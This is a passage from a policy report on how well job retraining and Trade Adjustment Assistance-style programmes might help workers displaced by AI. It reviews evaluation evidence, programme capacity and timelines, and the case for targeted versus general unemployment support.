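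Retraining that works in one place does not always work elsewhere. Year Up's estimated effect grew from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, then fell to $9,077 for 2022. The effects were large and growing in some cities but much smaller in others, where they never improved. Year Up did best where it placed more of its trainees in the jobs it had trained them for. Roodman and Massenkoff report that attempts to copy successful sector programmes have often failed.

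Work Shift, a newsletter about job training, reports that, according to the full review, the successful programmes screen applicants intensively, and most people in the 56 studies were young or had low incomes. A randomised trial compares only applicants who passed the screening, so the gain is real for them, but the trial doesn't show what the same course would do for a 52-year-old claims processor whom a programme might never have admitted.

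### Trainees from AI-exposed occupations

The most direct evidence on AI comes from people who trained under the Workforce Investment Act and its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) started with more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023, and matched trainees with people who had received only job-search help. Each pair left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad group of occupations, with similar AI exposure. The pairs were also as similar as possible in age, sex, education, location and other characteristics.

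Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter after training, or roughly 14 percent, than the workers they were matched with. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more than those from highly exposed ones. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained less, about $1,040 per quarter.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people leaving them typically move into more exposed work at higher pay, compared with their matches. This is a share of occupations, not the share of displaced workers for whom training would succeed.

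These results are much better than those from the trials, but there are several reasons to be careful with them. The study follows earnings for only three quarters after training and doesn't count the income people gave up while they trained. If they gave up $10,000, as in Hyman's study of TAA, a gain of $1,470 per quarter would take almost seven quarters to make up for it.

Caseworkers decided who could train, and they may have picked people who were likely to do well anyway. The two groups had similar earnings beforehand, which eases this concern. But Chetty and colleagues found that reliable comparisons needed long work histories, and this study has only three quarters of earlier earnings.

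The main sample of 108,215 periods of training is also a small part of the original data, because most records lacked occupation codes and the researchers required earnings in every quarter they observed. The earnings requirement leaves out people who did not find work after training, but Hyman, Lahey and colleagues report nearly identical results without it, so the missing occupation codes may be the bigger concern.

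"AI-exposed" also has a broad meaning here. The study uses a 2017 score of how suitable an occupation's tasks are for machine learning, and counts the top half as highly exposed. The most common highly exposed occupations among trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Few of these people can have lost their jobs to language models, since most trained before ChatGPT came out. The study shows how workers from such occupations fare after losing a job for any reason, usually while other employers are still hiring for the same work.

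That last condition may be the most important. In a later version of the study, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, which they attribute mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations. In the earlier version, they noted that gains were largest when employers were short of workers. If AI reduced hiring in many office occupations at once, the pre-2020 figure might be a better guide. However, a review of more than 200 evaluations suggested that programmes like these work better when jobs are scarce.

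Jacobs and Canedy reach a gloomier conclusion from records of the same federal programmes. In about 23 million completed periods of participation, 45 percent of people with usable records returned to the industry they had come from and 27 percent to the same occupation. Only about 5 percent of participants received any training, so these figures mostly describe people who got job-search help. The two studies are therefore compatible, because training may help the few who get it even though many participants return to the kind of work they had lost. Jacobs and Canedy found the best outcomes among apprentices, but without a control group they can't tell whether the apprenticeships caused them.

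### From factory workers to office workers

Part of TAA's benefit came from helping people leave places where factories had closed. In counties with above-average unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to a different local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Such moves would probably help less with job loss from AI. A customer service representative can already work for a bank, an airline or a hospital, but if all three use the same software, she needs a different occupation because changing industry or city won't restore her job.

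It is hard to know which occupation to train for. Between 2001 and 2007, computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator were among the most popular choices for TAA trainees. These looked like sensible alternatives to factory work at the time, but software can now do much of the work. Medical assistant and nursing aide were also popular and have held up better. However, Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of trainees under the current federal programme already go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. An accounts clerk who retrained as a nursing assistant might be safer from AI but permanently poorer.

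Many workers exposed to AI start from a stronger position than laid-off factory workers did. The working paper *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-average scores. The other 10.8 million are less able to adapt, and a retraining programme would do best to concentrate on them. The score is a prediction from workers' characteristics, and nobody has yet tested it against a large loss of office jobs.

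Better-paid workers also have more income to lose. Work Shift reports a warning from Roodman and Massenkoff that sector programmes aren't meant for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to get back to their old incomes. TAA's evaluations can't show whether retraining would work for these professionals, because Hyman's sample excludes people earning more than $50,000 a year.

Wage insurance is probably the part of TAA best suited to AI-driven job loss, since nobody has to guess which occupations will survive. But TAA's limits would make it much less generous for office workers. If a claims adjuster went from $75,000 a year to $45,000, they would lose $60,000 over two years. Wage insurance would replace half of that without a limit, but only a sixth under the old $10,000 limit. The evidence comes from people around 50, and wage insurance cannot help a graduate who was never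 hired, because there is no previous wage to insure.

The number of people who need help at the same time could matter as much as any of these differences. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy with a limited number of instructors and training places. When AI spreads faster, displaced workers wait longer to retrain, and more of them give up and leave the labour force. In the main scenario, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good when AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use. That share rises to 26 percent when AI takes 4.4 years, although AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in both cases.

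These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the queue is a real concern. The TAA evaluations compared people who got help with people who didn't, when the programme was a small part of the labour market. They could not show what would happen if several million office workers applied for the same courses, and then the same jobs, within a year or two.

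## How fast and how widely help can reach displaced workers

Workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade could get Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) only after the Department of Labor decided that trade had caused their job losses. The state then had to find and enrol them. Most of the people who qualified never took part.

### From petition to enrolment

The process began with a petition. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2021 Annual Report* (2022), two workers from a company could file one, as could a company official, a union, a state workforce official or the operator of a local public job centre. States filed about four-fifths of petitions, so workers depended heavily on state staff noticing their layoff. During the pandemic, states moved many of those staff to work on unemployment claims, and new petitions fell from 1,245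 in fiscal 2020 to 731 in fiscal 2021.

An investigator then checked whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. A group could qualify if its employer's sales or production had fallen while competing imports rose, or if the employer had moved the work abroad. Workers at a supplier could qualify if at least 20 percent of its business came from a firm whose workers the department had already certified.

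If the investigator approved the petition, the department certified the whole group and notified the state. The state obtained a list of the workers and told them they could apply at a job centre. Each worker still had to meet the conditions for each benefit.

In fiscal 2021 the U.S. Department of Labor took a median of 71 days to certify a Trade Adjustment Assistance petition, up from 43 in 2018, and a median of 153 days to deny one. According to the department's *Petition Statistics FAQ*, the count begins when it opens a case, so these figures exclude the time before anyone filed and the time the state needed afterwards to reach the workers. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) puts the full wait between layoff and help at months or even years in many cases. In an extreme example from the department's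 *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program FY 2023 Annual Report*, an Oregon man whose timber mill closed in June 2010 learned that he could retrain only years later, when he visited a job centre to look for better work. He finished a nursing course in 2023.

Take-up was low. From fiscal 2017 to 2021 the department certified groups covering about 467,000 workers, and about 71,000 people left the programme after using it. This suggests that roughly 15 percent of certified workers took part. The estimate is rough because some participants had qualified before 2017 and some certified workers never lost their jobs. Only about half of those who left in 2021 had received training.

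The share of all trade-displaced workers whom Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached is hard to estimate. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth compares the loss of as many as 2 million jobs to Chinese imports with the 130,000 workers a year whom TAA covered in 2004–2006. Fewer than 50,000 of those workers entered training each year. If the 2 million losses were spread over ten years, trainees would equal at most a quarter of the jobs lost. A narrower estimate of 76,000 manufacturing jobs lost a year would raise that limit to two-thirds, and neither estimate includes jobs lost to trade with other countries. After more than a decade of research, economists still disagree about how many jobs were lost to Chinese imports, so estimates of jobs lost to AI will probably be even less certain.

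### A programme closed to new workers

Congress last renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2015, in a law that set an end date for the programme. On 1 July 2021 the programme switched to narrower rules that excluded service workers. A year later the Department of Labor had to stop investigating petitions.

After the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program ended, certified workers could get help only if they had been laid off by 30 June 2022. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) lists 1,925 Electrolux workers in Tennessee who were certified but still employed on that date. They had qualified before losing their jobs, as an early warning is meant to make possible, but lost their eligibility because their layoffs came after the cutoff.

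Petitions kept coming, and 1,147 were waiting by 3 March 2025. They covered 192,296 workers, including staff at Google, Intuit and the call-centre company Teleperformance. The U.S. Department of Labor shut down its online filing system that May. In September 2026 the department still said on its website that it could not accept new petitions, but it also gave a fax number and an email address for sending them.

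The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the programme. A 2026 U.S. House bill would revive it, repeal the 2021 restrictions and let a single worker file a petition. Like the AI reporting bills, it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.

### What a laid-off worker can get now

The remaining federal help doesn't depend on why someone lost a job. After a large layoff, and often before it, a state rapid-response team visits the employer and tells workers how to claim benefits and find job-search help. States pay for these teams out of their federal grants for dislocated workers. In fiscal 2021, 84 percent of new TAA participants had received this service. Rapid response works best when there is a WARN notice and a worksite to visit, so it is likely to miss a firm that lays off three people.

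The dislocated worker programme under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act offers job-search help and sometimes pays for training. States also run reemployment services for people on unemployment insurance. They pick out claimants who seem likely to run out of benefits and call them in to review their eligibility and plan their job search. This help can arrive within weeks of a layoff, but it is usually one or two meetings rather than a training course.

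Training is much scarcer than job-search help. The dislocated worker programme trained 37,119 people in the year to June 2025, according to Labor Department figures cited by Levy Yeyati. In 2023–2025, 3.3 million long-tenured workers were displaced, or 1.1 million a year, so the programme could train about 3.4 percent of them even if it took nobody else. The share is 1.5 percent for displaced workers of any tenure.

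Many displaced workers don't want training, and some pay for it themselves or use student aid. But even if only one in five long-tenured displaced workers wanted federally funded training, they would need about 220,000 places a year, six times the number now trained. At the average Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) cost of $15,972 per trainee in fiscal 2023, those places would cost $3.5 billion a year, excluding any income support.

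Reviving TAA on its old scale would not close the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2012) gives a yearly cap of $575 million for training and other reemployment services. If all of it went to training, it would cover about 36,000 people at the 2023 cost per person. Together with those in the present programme, they would make up less than 7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers.

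### What happens when the queue grows

These shares come from an ordinary period. Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* models what happens when displacement speeds up and the queue for help grows.

AI adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end, until AI does 35 percent of the work. Each displaced worker joins a pool of people retraining or looking for a new job. The number who succeed each year is

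completions = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U / Z))

where U is the number in the pool and Z is the most people the system can process in a year. With a small pool, nearly everyone moves through at the normal rate of 1.26 completions per person per year, or about nine and a half months each. As the pool grows, completions approach the ceiling Z and each person waits longer.

In the main scenario, Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce. The average wait would be about a year if 1 percent of the workforce were in the pool, and about 25 months if 5 percent were. While they wait, some people decide they would be better off leaving the labour force, for instance by retiring or claiming disability insurance. A wave of retrained workers also pushes down wages in the jobs they enter, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

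Several of the model's numbers come from real records. The normal completion rate is based on about 90,000 training periods under the federal dislocated worker programme, counting only those that led to a job. A benchmark for leaving the labour force comes from the January 2024 Displaced Worker Supplement. Levy Yeyati counted displaced workers who had left the labour force after drawing unemployment benefits or working again, and got a rate of 8 percent overall, 4 percent for people under 35 and 18 percent for those aged 55 to 67. Studies of extended unemployment benefits show how strongly people respond when waiting becomes more attractive.

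Levy Yeyati set the model to reproduce that 8 percent under slow adoption, so only the rise to 26 percent under fast adoption is a finding. With half the capacity, the share rises from 24 to 45 percent.

Levy Yeyati also calculates that AI would have to raise productivity by 7.2 percent to make the faster path worthwhile if people's time outside work has value, and by 12.0 percent if only output counts. The paper's two scenarios based on OECD estimates have gains of 4.1 and 9.4 percent, so faster adoption might or might not be worthwhile.

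At the peak of the slower path, crowding means that each additional displaced worker delays others, costing them a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. Doubling capacity cuts that cost to 0.31 years. Places that exist before the peak are therefore worth much more than places added after it, which is a good reason for planners to want an early warning.

The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured Z. Z covers every route back to work, including finding a similar job without any training, so the count of 37,119 federal trainees is little guide to its size. Levy Yeyati treats Z as a scenario and also assumes the shape of the equation. The modelled displacement is also far beyond anything in current data. With a US labour force of about 170 million, the slower path displaces 4.5 million people a year at its peak and the faster one nearly 15 million, compared with about 2.5 million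 a year in 2023–2025. The model is good evidence that speed can matter even when the total does not change, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### From the first layoff to a finished course

In the earlier California example, AI causes 5,000 extra layoffs a month from 1 January 2027, and the state has about an even chance of having declared an alarm by late November.

The table compares a legislature that approves funding nine months after the alarm with an automatic trigger that releases it after one month. In both cases the state then needs three months to contact workers, assess them and book courses. These three delays are assumptions. Training takes 17 months, the average for people who completed it under Trade Adjustment Assistance in fiscal 2023.

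| Event | Money voted after the alarm | Automatic trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layoffs | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Alarm | End of November 2027 (11 months) | End of November 2027 (11 months) |
| Money available | End of August 2028 (9 months) | End of December 2027 (1 month) |
| First courses begin | End of November 2028 (3 months) | End of March 2028 (3 months) |
| First courses end | End of April 2030 (17 months) | End of August 2029 (17 months) |
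| Total | 40 months | 32 months |

Training is the longest stage with or without an automatic trigger, and detection is the second longest. The trigger saves eight months compared with waiting for the legislature to vote. With the trigger, 75,000 people would have lost their jobs by the time the first courses began, compared with 115,000 without it, though many of them would have found other work by then.

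Nine months could easily be too optimistic. A fund that Congress created in 1993 for communities hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement took over three years to write its guidelines and start paying out, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. TAA has gone more than four years without renewal. If the money took longer than 17 months, funding would become the longest stage. Congress can act in weeks, as it did with unemployment benefits in March 2020, but that shock was obvious. Job losses from AI that become visible only after 11 months of careful statistics are unlikely to create the same urgency.

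Shorter courses would help more than a faster vote, if they worked. With six-month courses, the automatic version would take 21 months, and detection would be the longest stage. But Hyman found that TAA's gains faded in states where training was brief, so shorter courses could also be less effective.

Income support has to arrive much sooner than training. Under the sample rule, the state would usually declare a watch about a month before the first claimants ran out of benefits in early July. If a watch released 20 more weeks of benefits, those claimants would have an income until the second half of November. The first courses would still start four months after that, even with the automatic trigger. Because false watches would be fairly common, it makes sense to attach cheap or easily reversed help to a watch and save the large training budget for an alarm.

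The United States already has one automatic extension of unemployment benefits, the Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970 and adds 13 to 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Equitable Growth reports that the programme has done little in recessions because its triggers are badly designed, and that Congress has instead voted for temporary expansions nine times. The Trade Act of 1974 also created a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into practice.

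An AI trigger would need a rule for how much to spend as well as when to start. If a fifth of the 5,000 workers laid off each month in California took a course, tuition at TAA's 2023 cost would be about $16 million for each month of layoffs, or $192 million a year, which is a third of TAA's old national cap.

### Help for AI job losses or for all job losses

Some advocates want a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for AI. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* calls it "AI Adjustment Assistance". Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) proposed extending TAA to people displaced by AI and robotics. The Century Foundation treats TAA as a "ready-made model" for job loss caused by technology. On this view, workers can adapt to slow change by themselves, but when change is fast, many lose their jobs at once, lack the skills for other work, and need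 more than ordinary unemployment benefits.

President Kennedy also argued for the original programme on grounds of fairness. If a policy or technology benefits the country as a whole, the people it injures should not bear the full loss. Helping them may also have a political benefit. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth cites research finding that voters in the 2004 election punished the incumbent party more for job losses from foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where more workers had applied for TAA and been refused.

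Opponents of targeted aid think nobody knows enough to choose whom to help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists, and demand for radiologists then grew. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it. The article argues that "we don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and recommends repairing unemployment insurance, which exists in every state and pays laid-off workers whatever the cause of the layoff.

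Unemployment insurance provides limited help in some states. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for at most 12 weeks, and Equitable Growth notes that Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Like unemployment insurance, certification would not help a graduate who was never hired, because there would be no layoff to investigate.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth favours general support with a smaller targeted supplement. It argues that helping a well-paid worker displaced by AI far more generously than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason would be perverse. Administrators of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) also put so much effort into excluding ineligible workers that they failed to reach many eligible ones. In the programme's first years, workers filed 26 petitions and the government approved none before November 1969. The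 approval rate later fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach, and this drop was too fast to be explained by a fall in the share of job losses caused by trade.

A comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations might show that a city has 80 fewer jobs because of AI, but it can't identify which 80 people lost those jobs or were never hired, so it isn't enough to certify workers for help. To certify a group, an investigator would need evidence from a particular workplace, such as which tasks the software took over and when. Getting that evidence is feasible where an employer replaced its own staff. Investigators checked similar facts for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), where more than half of the workers certified in fiscal 2021 came from firms that had moved production or services abroad.

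Showing that AI caused a layoff is much harder when the firm lost business to a competitor that uses AI. Trade investigators could look at import figures for the same product, but customs records don't cover work done by software. The unticked boxes on New York's layoff notices suggest that relying on employers to admit the cause would not solve the problem. If each group of workers also had to wait 71 days, the typical time for a TAA certification, the first courses in the automatic version of the timeline would start in June 2028 instead of March.

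General support doesn't require anyone to establish why a particular worker lost their job. The statistics only have to show how many people are losing jobs, where, and how long they stay out of work. The California tracker's claims data come close to showing this, although they miss people who never file a claim.

General support also wastes less money on a false alarm, because the money still goes to people who have lost their jobs. With the invented costs used earlier, the state should act once the probability of a real loss passes 20 percent. If half of the money spent on a false alarm did some good, that threshold would fall to about 11 percent, and the state could act sooner, on weaker evidence.

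The Washington Center for Equitable Growth suggests a compromise for the targeted part: workers from designated high-risk occupations or industries would qualify automatically when they lost their jobs. No investigator would have to study each layoff, but who gets help would then depend on which occupations were listed. Whether 2.8 million customer service representatives were covered could depend on which exposure score was used. A list based on measured job losses would be easier to defend, but the Displaced Worker Supplement samples too few people in any one occupation to support one. The wage records of the four states that already collect occupations would be a better place to start.
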